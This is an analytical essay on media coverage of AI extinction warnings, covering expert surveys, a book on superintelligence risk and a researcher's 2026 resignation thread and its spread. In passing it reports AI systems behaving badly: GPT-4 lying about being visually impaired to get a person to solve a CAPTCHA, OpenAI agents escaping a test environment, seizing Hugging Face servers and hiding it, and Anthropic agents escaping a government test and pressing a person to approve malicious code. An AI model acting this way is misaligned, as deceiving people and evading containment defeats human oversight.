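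John Mecklin, the *Bulletin*'s editor in chief, discussed the statement a week later by email with Mike Laws, in the Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023). Mecklin was milder than Goudarzi. The warnings would be useful, in his opinion, if they led governments to take AI's possible harms seriously and begin designing rules for it. Laws raised an awkward point: veterans of the Manhattan Project had founded the *Bulletin* in 1945 to warn about the bomb they had helped build, so why should it hold the same behaviour against AI's creators? Mecklin saw no inconsistency. Goudarzi had merely noted that opinions differed, he wrote, and the magazine has always published conflicting ones. (That undersells the article, which suggested that the loudest voices might not be the clearest or most transparent.)

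Mecklin had given a general rule for covering such risks a year earlier, in a discussion of climate journalism. He said the *Bulletin* covers "the most important things first and most strongly", since without a civilisation there would be no other issues to report. Laws and his co-author, Jon Allsop, came close to extending the rule to AI. They wrote that even if experts disagreed about the threat, the debate itself seemed to make AI an existential question, and journalists might have to get used to covering it that way. But Mecklin would not rank AI beside nuclear weapons. He said that experts differed over whether machine superintelligence would ever exist, and that the board that sets the magazine's Doomsday Clock had discussed their differences. An editor who accepts the rule still has to decide how much space to give a danger that may be the most important story in the world but may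 also never materialise.

### Half of AI researchers, 10 percent

The survey figure, which was already circulating when the statement came out, comes from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. The group wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at either of two major machine-learning conferences in 2021. It received 738 responses, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17 percent.

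To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gave each person a random selection of questions. One asked how likely it was that people's inability to control future AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." The median answer was 10 percent, so at least half of those who answered gave that figure or a higher one. Only 162 people answered this question, according to Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025).

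Another 149 people answered a broader question, about AI advances causing the same outcome in any way, and their median was 5 percent, lower than the figure that became famous. The narrower question should not have the higher median, because extinction through loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. AI Impacts suggested that the difference might be due to chance, because different people answered each version, or to a known tendency to find more specific stories more plausible.

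All respondents received a third question, in which they had to assume that machines would someday do every task better and more cheaply than people. They then divided 100 percent among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)." The median for the worst outcome was 5 percent, though 48 percent of respondents gave it at least 10 percent and a quarter gave it zero.

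Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who founded the Center for Humane Technology, did most to spread the figure. They presented slides on AI's dangers to the heads of institutions and major media organisations in New York, Washington and San Francisco. The version the center published says half of AI researchers see a chance of 10 percent or more "that humans will go extinct" through failing to control AI. That wording omits disempowerment, although the respondents may have been thinking of it. BroBible's headline, *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct*, also left out the 10 percent. This makes the headline an understatement, because about three quarters of respondents gave the extremely bad outcome some chance above zero. Without the number, readers can't tell whether the researchers consider extinction likely or barely possible.

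Lester Holt reported the survey figure accurately on *NBC Nightly News* in March 2023. As transcribed in *Video Link*, he said that nearly half the researchers surveyed saw at least a 10 percent chance of "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction." That result comes from the question all respondents were asked, and Holt kept the percentage of researchers, the probability and the vague wording of the outcome in one sentence of a short segment. TheWrap's *‘The Social Dilemma’ Contributors Warn NBC News’ Lester Holt* had previewed the interview by quoting Harris's warning that nobody could simply pull the plug.

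Holt then asked Raskin for his own estimate. "I don't know!" Raskin said. He compared the situation to boarding an aeroplane when half the engineers who built it say there is a 10 percent chance it will crash and kill everyone. "Leave me at the gate!" said Holt. The comparison explains very well why a 10 percent risk is intolerable, but it makes the estimate seem much firmer than it is. Aeroplane engineers can inspect the aeroplane, whereas AI Impacts' respondents were guessing about machines that no one had designed, and most of them had probably not helped to build the leading systems of the day.

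On 23 March 2023 a science communicator who often explains AI on Dutch television used the same figure in a segment of about two and a half minutes on a talk show on the country's main public channel. According to a Dutch viewer who translated the remarks, he said that of 50 percent of researchers, 10 percent believe AI will end humanity. Taken literally, that means one researcher in twenty is certain of it, which understates the survey's finding that about half the researchers gave a catastrophe at least a 10 percent chance. He then described how the AI model GPT-4 had lied to a person, claiming to be visually impaired so that the person would solve an online test meant to keep machines out. He ended by wondering why anyone would work on a technology "that has a 10% probability of ending humanity," which presented the researchers' guess as a property of the technology.

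The first mistake is common enough that AI Impacts had warned against a version of it. Its *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* explains that "median 5%" means that the researcher in the middle of the range of opinion puts the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent, not that 5 percent of researchers expect one. The second mistake reappeared when the next survey came out, in Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*. The headline presented the middle answer as the respondents' joint finding, although their answers had ranged from zero to very high.

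### Objections to the question

That second survey, which AI Impacts ran in October 2023, went to about 20,000 authors from six publication venues instead of two, and 2,778 responded. It addressed the complaint that few people had answered the famous question. This time 661 people answered it, and 51 percent of them gave a probability of at least 10 percent. On the question that went to everyone, the share giving at least 10 percent fell from 48 to 38 percent. "Half of AI researchers" is therefore still defensible for the famous question but too high for the one everyone received.

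Some researchers thought the survey's questions were loaded. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read them and declined to take part. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he especially objected to having to assume that machines better than people at everything will exist. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face pointed out that AI Impacts had not included the main conferences on AI ethics. Critics also noted that some of the group's money came from funders linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that takes extinction risk very seriously.

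Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, addressed possible selection bias in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025). She wrote that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that AI Impacts paid people to take the survey so that it would not attract only those with strong opinions. About 95 percent of those who answered one question reached the end, so few can have quit when they reached the questions about extinction. Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of machines smarter than humans, and who are therefore unlikely to be activists, also gave a median of 5 percent for extinction or disempowerment.

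This is a convincing answer to the charge that worried people flooded the survey, but a weaker one to Dietterich's other complaint, that respondents were not doing a careful risk analysis. Grace largely concedes that point. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times apart, depending on how the researchers asked. The lower estimates came from people who had first seen examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning. Grace replies that she knows of only one experiment with so large an effect, and that AI researchers who have thought a lot about the issue give similar or somewhat higher numbers. She also admits that many respondents may have had disempowerment or some other disaster in mind instead of literal extinction. The surveys are good evidence that worry about AI extends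 well beyond a few famous names, but poor evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

### Three percent

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked AI researchers a different question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The team invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers and kept 4,260 completed surveys, 3,718 of which included an answer to this question. Respondents answered in their own words, and the team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories. Malicious use came first with 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Existential risk accounted for 3.4 percent.

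O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a correction to public debate, and they criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as forecasters. Grace has criticised their survey for its response rate, which she puts at 4 percent and they report as 7.6 percent. Both figures are correct, because 7.6 percent counts everyone who started the survey and 4 percent counts only the responses the team analysed. AI Impacts' 15 percent response rate also counts anyone who entered an answer, so 7.6 percent is the closer comparison.

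The same people could produce both survey results. Suppose that, of 100 researchers, 50 think there is a 10 percent chance that AI someday causes a catastrophe, and 50 think the chance is 1 percent. All 100 are nearly certain that criminals will use AI for fraud within a few years. If AI Impacts asks them for a probability, it will find that half see at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. If the London team asks the same 100 people for their greatest worry, three might name extinction, because nothing else would be as bad, while the other 97 name fraud, false information or lost jobs, which they expect much sooner. The team will then report 3 percent, though nobody has changed their mind or contradicted themselves.

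The results are still in some tension. If you multiply probability by the number of deaths, as Gowers did, a 10 percent chance of extinction outweighs almost any other harm. If half of AI researchers believed in that 10 percent chance and reasoned this way, far more than 3 percent should have named it. Most people surely do not worry in proportion to expected deaths, and many researchers are probably not firmly committed to their percentages. Either could explain the gap.

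The 3 percent also depends on how the team drew its categories. It counted "alignment and control" separately, at 4 percent, and "disempowerment" at 1 percent. Together with existential risk, these make at most 8.4 percent, since one answer could fall into up to three categories. That is close to the 8.8 percent for misinformation. Some answers about malicious use may have concerned catastrophes too, though few people specified what kind of use they feared. Merging categories also raises the totals for other concerns, as nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) cautioned that the team had asked its questions before reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem in steps before they answer.

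The London team then shortened its own result in much the way journalists had shortened AI Impacts'. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, wrote a popular account titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and answered the question with "Our survey suggests not." But the survey measured only which worry came first, so its count for extinction left out anyone who ranked it second, even if they were very concerned about it.

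### A book title

Karanam's article opens by citing the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as an example of the alarm that the survey was meant to correct. The book came out on 16 September 2025. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that has studied the dangers of advanced AI for two decades, and Soares is its president.

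The title fairly summarizes the book's thesis but omits a condition. In the fuller version, quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, everyone dies if any group builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques." The title alone applies to any superintelligence, however people make it. The fuller claim is about what developers do not yet understand, which leaves open the possibility that better understanding will someday make superintelligence safe to build.

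The book is deliberately blunt. *Book Review*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a disagreement among people who worry about AI. Some think moderate language keeps academics, companies and governments willing to listen. MIRI thinks the public is tired of careful messaging and might rise up against AI if someone stated the case plainly. According to the essay, both camps believe what they say, and each also thinks its own message is better public relations.

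Bluntness was an effective way to get airtime. MIRI's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies release day* (2025) lists a *New York Times* profile of Yudkowsky, an interview on the newspaper's podcast *Hard Fork*, a long excerpt in *The Atlantic* and an appearance by Soares on *War Room*, the podcast of Steve Bannon, formerly Donald Trump's chief strategist. AARP, the American organisation for older people, included the book in a list of autumn reading. Within days, Yudkowsky and Soares had also appeared live on CNN and ABC News Live. The book reached seventh on the *Times*'s combined print and e-book nonfiction list and eighth in hardcover, according to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*.

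It is less clear how much of the book's argument the coverage included. A review in Lawfare argued that the thesis depends on three questions the book leaves unsettled: how hard it is to give AI the goals people intend, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. A news report that mentioned any of these questions would give its audience more to consider than how confident the authors are.

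The *Times* profile, *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), opens with Yudkowsky's confidence. Kevin Roose, who had also covered the 22-word statement, recalls that at their first meeting Yudkowsky put the chance that AI would kill Roose at 99.5 percent. Roose then compares him to a doomsday preacher. This memorable introduction invites readers to ask what sort of man says such things before they ask whether he has a reason.

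NPR's report that September kept more of the reasoning. The written introduction to Kaste's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* says that the machine-learning methods behind ChatGPT have made it harder to work out how to align AI with human interests, which is the book's answer to the first of Lawfare's questions. The introduction then says there is "a chance" that a superhuman intelligence would quickly wipe people out, a much weaker claim than the book's title. It gives no reason why the machine would do so, and it frames the subject as a story about tensions in Silicon Valley. NPR also offered a longer episode on the arguments for and against, and a reading list with the *Atlantic* excerpt, a rebuttal from the same magazine, research on deception by AI systems, and evidence that AI was not yet speeding up the development of more capable AI. A listener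 could have learned far more about the dispute from these than from any short report, but most listeners probably did not follow the links.

In *Apocalypse Now?*, published a month after the book came out, the Fox News media analyst Howard Kurtz (2025) tried to explain why so many journalists had become alarmed. He never mentions the book, and his examples are two opinion essays. In the first, for *The New York Times*, Stephen Witt reported that Bengio had trouble sleeping for fear that an AI would engineer a pathogen to eliminate humanity. Kurtz noted that Witt also quoted Meta's AI chief, who foresees prosperity, and asked which of the two men readers would remember: "I'd wager it's the guy who can't sleep." This is the most perceptive point in the column, because a report can give both sides equal space and still leave most of its audience remembering only one.

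The rest of Kurtz's explanation is weaker. He thinks people spent a year happily using AI for homework help and funny pictures, then became warier as they saw creepier uses, such as fake videos of Malcolm X and Whitney Houston. That may explain some unease about AI, but fake videos have little to do with extinction.

The column includes two parts of the book's argument but gives the reasons for neither. The first is the motive. Kurtz quotes the second essay, by the political scientist Eric Oliver in *The Washington Post*, on the fear that autonomous AI systems would try to eradicate people "as a threat to their survival." The second is loss of control. Kurtz finds it "counter-intuitive" that scientists cannot control something they created, and strange that they "didn't – or couldn't – build in some safety measures." Hinton had answered much the same objection from Scott Pelley on *60 Minutes*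 two years earlier, and one sentence of that answer would have explained what puzzled Kurtz.

Oliver had also written that some industry leaders put the probability of such a cataclysm at 25 percent, "though the data behind those estimates remains mysterious." Kurtz quoted the whole sentence, including the caveat, and then began his next sentence with "So there's a 1 in 4 chance."

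## The resignation of Jacob Coxon, September 2026

Jacob Coxon, 27, was little known outside the AI laboratories when he posted a warning about AI on X on the evening of 8 September 2026. Better-known people had been giving the same warning for years. Six days later, AI was the top story on the evening newscasts of ABC, NBC and CBS. Coxon's post contributed to that coverage, as did an essay by the head of the company he had left and the president's angry reaction to the essay.

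### Three years in the laboratories

Coxon worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from an enormous amount of text. His job was to make AI more capable, and he was not a safety researcher. He spent most of three years at OpenAI, then moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. Within a few months he decided that no private company could develop the technology safely while racing its competitors and China. This account comes from Amrith Ramkumar, who interviewed Coxon for *The Wall Street Journal* and described the conversation the next day in PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026).

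Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, according to his interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), though readers could easily infer a longer stay from his statement that he had spent the three years "at both OpenAI and Anthropic". Critics thought he had been there for even less time. In a reply reproduced in Osterhout's *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (2026), Ian Bremmer was surprised that Coxon could be so definitive "after six weeks on the job". Either figure is a good reason to discount what Coxon says about how Anthropic works. It matters less for his main claim, that the people building AI think it could kill everyone, because many of those people use X and could have contradicted him.

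Axios focused more on Coxon's finances. He had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from "juicing up" the company's value. He still owned OpenAI shares, so Ramkumar was slightly wrong to say on PBS that he no longer had "skin in the game." Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its rivals, but he feared it would, because companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. This complaint was milder than his first post, which accused both companies of not acting responsibly.

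### The evening of 8 September

The *Journal* published its story at about 7:46 p.m. Eastern time, and Coxon began posting 18 minutes later. Three accounts that specialise in AI policy shared his thread within 15 minutes. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, attributes this timing to an ordinary press embargo, in which a newspaper agrees to hold a story until a fixed time, though some sceptics thought it looked like a campaign. Paddo's explanation is surely right, but it means that the thread, unlike most resignation posts, had national newspaper coverage from the start.

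In the first of seven posts, Coxon announced that he had resigned and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." In the third, he wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who sound sensible in the press admit in private that they are afraid. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but felt they had to reach superintelligence first because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. Near the end, he wrote that the remedy might include a temporary ban on making models more capable.

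Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied 83 minutes after the first post. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the probability of that happening within the next decade above 10 percent and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) collected his post and others from the next day. Anna Wang, also of Anthropic, wrote that this was a common sentiment among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he did not know how likely literal extinction was but called the current pace "frankly terrifying." Drake Thomas of Anthropic said he would give up his equity "in a heartbeat" for a 1 percent better chance of survival.

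Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, also agreed. In a thread archived by the newsletter The Code, he wrote that the plan for aligning future AI, to the extent there is one, is to make AI systems good enough at alignment training to align their successors better than people can align today's systems.

Anthropic did not disown any of them. In a statement quoted in *Inside the growing fear that AI could wipe out humanity* (Shulman, 2026), the company praised its own safeguards and said the world would benefit from a lawful, verifiable way for the industry to pace the release of powerful models.

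### How many people saw it

News reports gave very different view counts for the post, mostly because the number was rising so fast. PBS News Hour said 70 million on the evening of 9 September, and Axios reported 115 million the same day. Forlini (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the count was over 150 million by the following afternoon. A copy of the post in *What will actually cause AI to 'kill all humans'* (Geudens, 2026) shows 167 million on 12 September. paddo counted 169 million on the 13th, and Osterhout's copy shows the same figure on the 15th. The post therefore got nearly nine tenths of its views on X in the first two days, and it had almost stopped spreading before the network newscasts led with AI.

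X counts a view when a post appears on a signed-in user's screen, whether or not the user reads it, and someone who scrolls past the same post five times can add five views. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) wrote of "over 100 million accounts on X" telling us something about public opinion, but this treats each view as a separate person and assumes that those people were supporters.

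The view counts also belong to the first post, which does not mention extinction. PBS and Axios both gave its total and then quoted the line about killing everyone as if it came from the same post. That line is in the third post, which had 24.1 million views in Zeteo's copy of 10 September, when the first had well over 100 million. Hubinger's reply, which displayed the third post beneath it, had 40.2 million, so more people may have read the line there than in Coxon's own post.

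### From X to the evening news

Television covered the story within a day. On 9 September PBS News Hour opened with it and gave it seven minutes. Geoff Bennett, who had questioned Hinton well in 2023, began by asking Ramkumar why this warning had broken through when people hear such warnings, in his words, "it feels like all the time now." Anderson Cooper interviewed Coxon on CNN that night, and Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a 10 percent chance of extinction was a reasonable estimate.

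He had a point about the frequency. On 28 August, eleven days before Coxon's post, *Good Morning America* broadcast a report of just under two minutes on much the same theme, *New warning on AI from companies developing the technology* (Schulze, 2026).

On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quoted a passage in which he argued that slowing down by even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to improve alignment. Sam Altman and Elon Musk also called for a slowdown. On Sunday Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," and told CBS's *Sunday Morning* that "we need to slow down", as CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) reported.

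President Trump rejected calls for an AI slowdown that same weekend. On Sunday, at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, he told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He said "negative forces" were predicting things that would not happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). On the morning of Monday the 14th, he said the only guardrail AI needed was "a strong and smart president" and belittled Amodei (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart*). *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (Scribner, 2026) describes this as his third rebuff in three days.

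That evening ABC, NBC and CBS all led their newscasts with AI, according to *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance* (Bonilla, 2026). Bonilla works for NewsBusters, a conservative site that monitors the media for liberal bias. He objected to ABC's and NBC's tone and preferred CBS's, but called AI the "consensus top story" on all three. His politics affect his opinion of the coverage much more than his report of which story came first.

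The most likely trigger is Trump's attack on Amodei. The same evening, PBS News' *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls to rein in rapidly* (2026) presented the day's news as the president rejecting oversight after Amodei's essay. It included an interview with Stephen Witt, whose sleepless scientist had caught Howard Kurtz's attention a year before. The timing probably helped too, since Amodei had published on a Saturday and Monday was the weekday newscasts' first chance to cover the essay. This evidence is circumstantial, because PBS's producers do not choose the lead story for ABC, NBC or CBS. But a quarrel between a president and the head of a famous company is a familiar kind of story for network newsrooms, and the researcher's resignation was by then six days old.

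The networks might have led with AI that Monday even if Coxon had not resigned. Amodei had signed a similar appeal in July, and rival chief executives joined his new call within the same news cycle, which suggests some preparation. But Coxon had made the question urgent, and interviewers asked Amodei about him.

### The earlier warnings that fewer people saw

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." The post got 6.1 million views. In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team with the warning that "the world is in peril", which got about a million views in 48 hours. Coxon's first post got more than 150 million in about the same time. Even Hubinger's reply had more than six times as many views as Leike's post, and a reply by Anna Wang, a little-known member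 of technical staff, had about twice as many as Sharma's warning.

In July 2026, after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a closed test environment, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. According to Lichtenberg, the signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. Semafor counted more than 1,200 names and adds Amodei and senior executives from Google DeepMind. By any ordinary standard of evidence, the letter carried much more weight than one man's thread. It has no comparable view count, but it clearly had less effect on public debate.

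These people gave different warnings, although Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's and paddo says that they all gave the same one. Leike complained about one company's priorities. According to NE Herald's *'World in peril'* (2026), Sharma's letter referred to the poets Rilke and William Stafford and to "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one. The July letter was about policy tools. Coxon's thread stated in plain language who was in danger (everyone), how soon (by 2030) and who was responsible. Plain language cannot fully explain a difference of 25 times or more, because Yudkowsky and Hinton had been plain for years, but it is odd to leave it out.

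### Why this one spread

Ramkumar gave Bennett several causes, including that the warning followed "several incidents of A.I. systems hacking other companies." In the July attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had taken control of servers and tried to hide what they had done. Agents built by Anthropic had also got out of a British government test and tried to persuade a real person to approve malicious code. Neither Leike nor Sharma could point to such incidents. A reader who would once have dismissed loss of control as science fiction now had an example of it, although the security experts in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026) thought the incidents called for tighter oversight rather than panic.

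The July letter is evidence against this explanation. Its signatories were responding directly to an escape, when the news was fresh, but they drew a smaller audience than Coxon did. The incidents probably made people more willing to believe him, but something else must have made them pay attention in September.

Lichtenberg's preferred explanation is the growing hostility to data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI. Americans had been evenly split between supporting them, opposing them and being undecided, but polls and tracking by Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup found that opinion turned against them in February and March 2026. By September, 64 percent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 percent were worried about electricity prices. In two other polls, at least 71 percent opposed a local data centre,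 making data centres less popular than nuclear power stations. Local opponents had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year. People who already resent AI companies are presumably quicker to share a post that accuses the companies of gambling with lives.

Public anger is a good explanation of why politicians were ready to respond, since Republican and Democratic governors had both moved to restrict data centres over the summer. It does not explain the timing well, because it grew over months and was already high when the letter came out in July, while Coxon's post reached most of its audience in 48 hours. The polls are also American, but British politicians reacted to the thread immediately.

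According to paddo, the replies explain the whole reaction. When earlier researchers resigned, their former colleagues kept quiet. This time the head of alignment science agreed within an hour and a half and gave a number, which turned one man's allegation into something close to an admission. Axios likewise wrote that Hubinger's support made the warning "vastly more explosive". Cal Newport, a computer scientist and critic of the warnings, had heard former employees make such claims before and found the replies more shocking than the resignation. Ramkumar pointed out that Anthropic's staff could have distanced themselves from Coxon, and that the story would then have gone quite differently.

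The July letter also counts against this explanation, since no warning has had more confirmation from people still employed at the laboratories. But those employees had agreed on a careful request to the government, while Hubinger wrote that his colleagues believed AI could kill all humans. Confirmation may need to be blunt to have this effect. A harder problem is that nobody outside X knows how fast Coxon's post was spreading before Hubinger replied. If it was already spreading fast, Hubinger may have replied because of its success instead of causing it. Wang and Thomas wrote 16 and 21 hours after the first post, when it had certainly already spread very widely.

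The remaining explanation doesn't depend on anything special about Coxon. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein define an availability cascade as a self-reinforcing process in which people come to find a claim plausible because they keep encountering it. People who hear the claim repeat it, and each repetition makes it easier to recall, so it seems better supported even if no one has added any evidence. A cascade can start for trivial reasons, such as the hour of a post or who happened to share it first, and can spread a true claim as easily as a false one. So, as Lichtenberg says, Coxon's enormous audience is no reason to think him more credible than Sharma.

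A cascade fits the episode's very steep rise and the millions of views that replies collected, but it would fit almost any popular post, which makes it a weak explanation of why this one spread. It also describes the public better than the laboratories. Hubinger and Marks already feared extinction and now said so, rather than coming to fear it from repeatedly seeing Coxon's post. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this a preference cascade, in which people who have been hiding an opinion reveal it once others have gone first. Coxon's claim about what executives say in private implied that such hidden opinions existed.

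The most plausible account on present evidence is that the summer's incidents and the data-centre backlash prepared an audience, the blunt thread and Hubinger's blunter reply started the spread, and repetition carried it further. X has data that could contradict this account, including minute-by-minute view counts. If views of Coxon's thread were already climbing steeply before Hubinger replied at 9:27 p.m., Hubinger's confirmation did not start the spread. If views grew faster soon afterwards, the confirmation probably sustained it. X could also check whether the post did unusually well in places with data-centre disputes, and how many views came from X's recommendation system rather than from people sharing the post.

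An experiment could test the mechanisms separately. Researchers could show people Coxon's thread by itself, with Hubinger's reply, or after a short account of the Hugging Face attack, and ask how believable it is and whether they would share it. They could also show some people the view count and hide it from others. If seeing the count alone makes the claim more believable, that would be a small version of the effect Kuran and Sunstein describe. Beliefs that rest on repetition should also fade more when the repetition stops than beliefs that rest on the hacking incidents.

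### The first political responses and the following weeks

Within about two days, Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell." In Britain, a former Treasury minister wanted a multinational treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models. Lichtenberg calls this response "immediate and bipartisan in a way none of the four prior episodes matched."

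Some of this political activity predated the thread. Bernie Sanders was already drafting his bill to pause AI development, as paddo notes, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, had recently introduced one that would make developers of powerful models install "kill switches." The July letter had also drawn political attention, and Trump had floated further controls on AI at the time, according to Semafor. In September, when far more people were paying attention, he moved in the opposite direction. Cruz's remark was striking from a Republican but committed him to nothing, and Ramkumar saw little agreement in Congress, even within each party, on what any regulation should contain.

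The thread gained about two million views between 12 and 13 September and hardly any after that. Interest in the subject lasted longer, partly because the thread had given producers new people to call. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June and publicly backed Coxon in September, was one of the experts on CBS's *Sunday Morning* on 27 September. Amodei returned to the argument later that autumn with the second part of his essay. These scattered examples don't show whether AI catastrophe remained a leading story through October and November or came back only when someone famous raised it. Answering that question requires a week-by-week count of newspaper and broadcast coverage rather than a cumulative total.

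## What two minutes, ten minutes and an hour can carry

People on television speak at about 150 words a minute. A two-minute report holds about 300 words, shared among the anchor, the reporter and any guests, while an hour of conversation holds about 9,000. In September 2026, evening newscasts, a public television interview, a radio explainer, a Sunday magazine programme and a long podcast interview all covered the same warning, which makes it possible to compare the formats.

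The figure of 150 words a minute is only an average. When Geoff Bennett interviewed Amrith Ramkumar on PBS News Hour the day after Jacob Coxon's resignation, they spoke about 1,400 words in seven minutes and 11 seconds, or nearly 200 a minute. Only about 60 of those words were Coxon's, in a quotation that Bennett read aloud.

### From 43 seconds to nine

The people in a recorded news story speak in sound bites, which have become much shorter. Daniel Hallin, a media scholar at the University of California, San Diego, timed them in American network coverage of presidential elections and found that the average fell from 43 seconds in 1968 to nine in 1988 (*Sound Bite News*, 1992). Kiku Adatto of Harvard separately timed presidential candidates' sound bites and got almost the same result, a fall from 42.3 seconds to 9.8. About a fifth of the candidates' sound bites lasted more than a minute in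 1968, and none did in 1988.

Erik Bucy and Maria Elizabeth Grabe extended the count to the four elections from 1992 to 2004 in *Taking Television Seriously* (2007). By 2004 the average sound bite was shorter than eight seconds. They also measured "image bites", in which viewers see a candidate but hear someone else, usually the reporter. These took up more of the coverage than the candidates' own speech.

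At 150 words a minute, the average sound bite was about 107 words long in 1968 and 22 in 1988. The Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction is also 22 words long. Coxon's sentence about what the people building AI believe has 18 words and takes about seven seconds to say, so it would fit as a sound bite in a 2004 newscast. Hinton's explanation to Bennett in 2023 of why an AI system might seek control took about 200 words, so an editor would have to cut most of it to make a sound bite.

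Hallin saw faults in the old newscasts too. Their long sound bites often let politicians ramble, and the newer reports were usually better organised and more analytical. Reporters in 1968 mostly passed on what people said, but by 1988 they used it as raw material for their own stories. Hallin attributed the change to better editing equipment, journalists' declining trust in officials after Vietnam and Watergate, and the networks' discovery that news could make money.

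All these studies timed election coverage, and a scientist may get more or less time than a candidate. But Hallin's point about the journalist's job applies to any report that relies on short quotations. If the expert gets nine seconds, the reporter has to explain how AI could escape human control, and the quality of the explanation depends on how well the reporter understands the subject.

Live interviews give guests longer to speak. Excluding greetings, Ramkumar spoke six times in the PBS segment, for an average of about 150 words or 47 seconds, slightly longer than Hallin's average for 1968. His longest answer lasted more than a minute. So a television segment doesn't need to last an hour for guests to finish their thoughts, as long as they are in the studio and the host waits.

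### The six parts of a full account

A full account of the warning has six parts: the claim, its probability, how it could come true, the evidence, the dissent and the remedy. An audience that hears only the claim learns only that the speaker is afraid. It needs the probability and the evidence to judge how afraid to be, an explanation of how the claim could come true to judge whether the fear makes sense, and the remedy to know what the speaker wants.

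The PBS segment included all six parts, and they took up surprisingly little of it. By a rough count, Bennett and Ramkumar spent 100 words on the claim, 55 on its probability, 140 on the mechanism, 50 on the evidence, 105 on the dissent and 60 on the remedy. The total is about 510 words, or just under three and a half minutes at an ordinary pace. The rest of the segment dealt mainly with Coxon's career, his colleagues' reaction and the difficulty of regulating AI. Drawing the boundaries between the parts a little differently would not bring the total down to 300 words.

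A two-minute report therefore has to leave something out. Once the claim had been stated, the mechanism and the dissent took the most words. Without them, the other four parts come to 265 words, which would fit. An editor can cut the mechanism and the report will still sound complete, because it has a warning, a number, an incident and a demand, and viewers may not notice that nobody has told them why the machine would do what the warning describes.

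Coxon gave several interviews. TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026) describes his conversation with Anderson Cooper on CNN. *One on One* (Markey, 2026) lists the subjects of the podcast version of his interview with Bret Baier of Fox News. Megyn Kelly, a former Fox News anchor who now has her own podcast and radio show, interviewed him on 10 September. Her programme's summary, *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path*, calls it his first long-form interview since the post.

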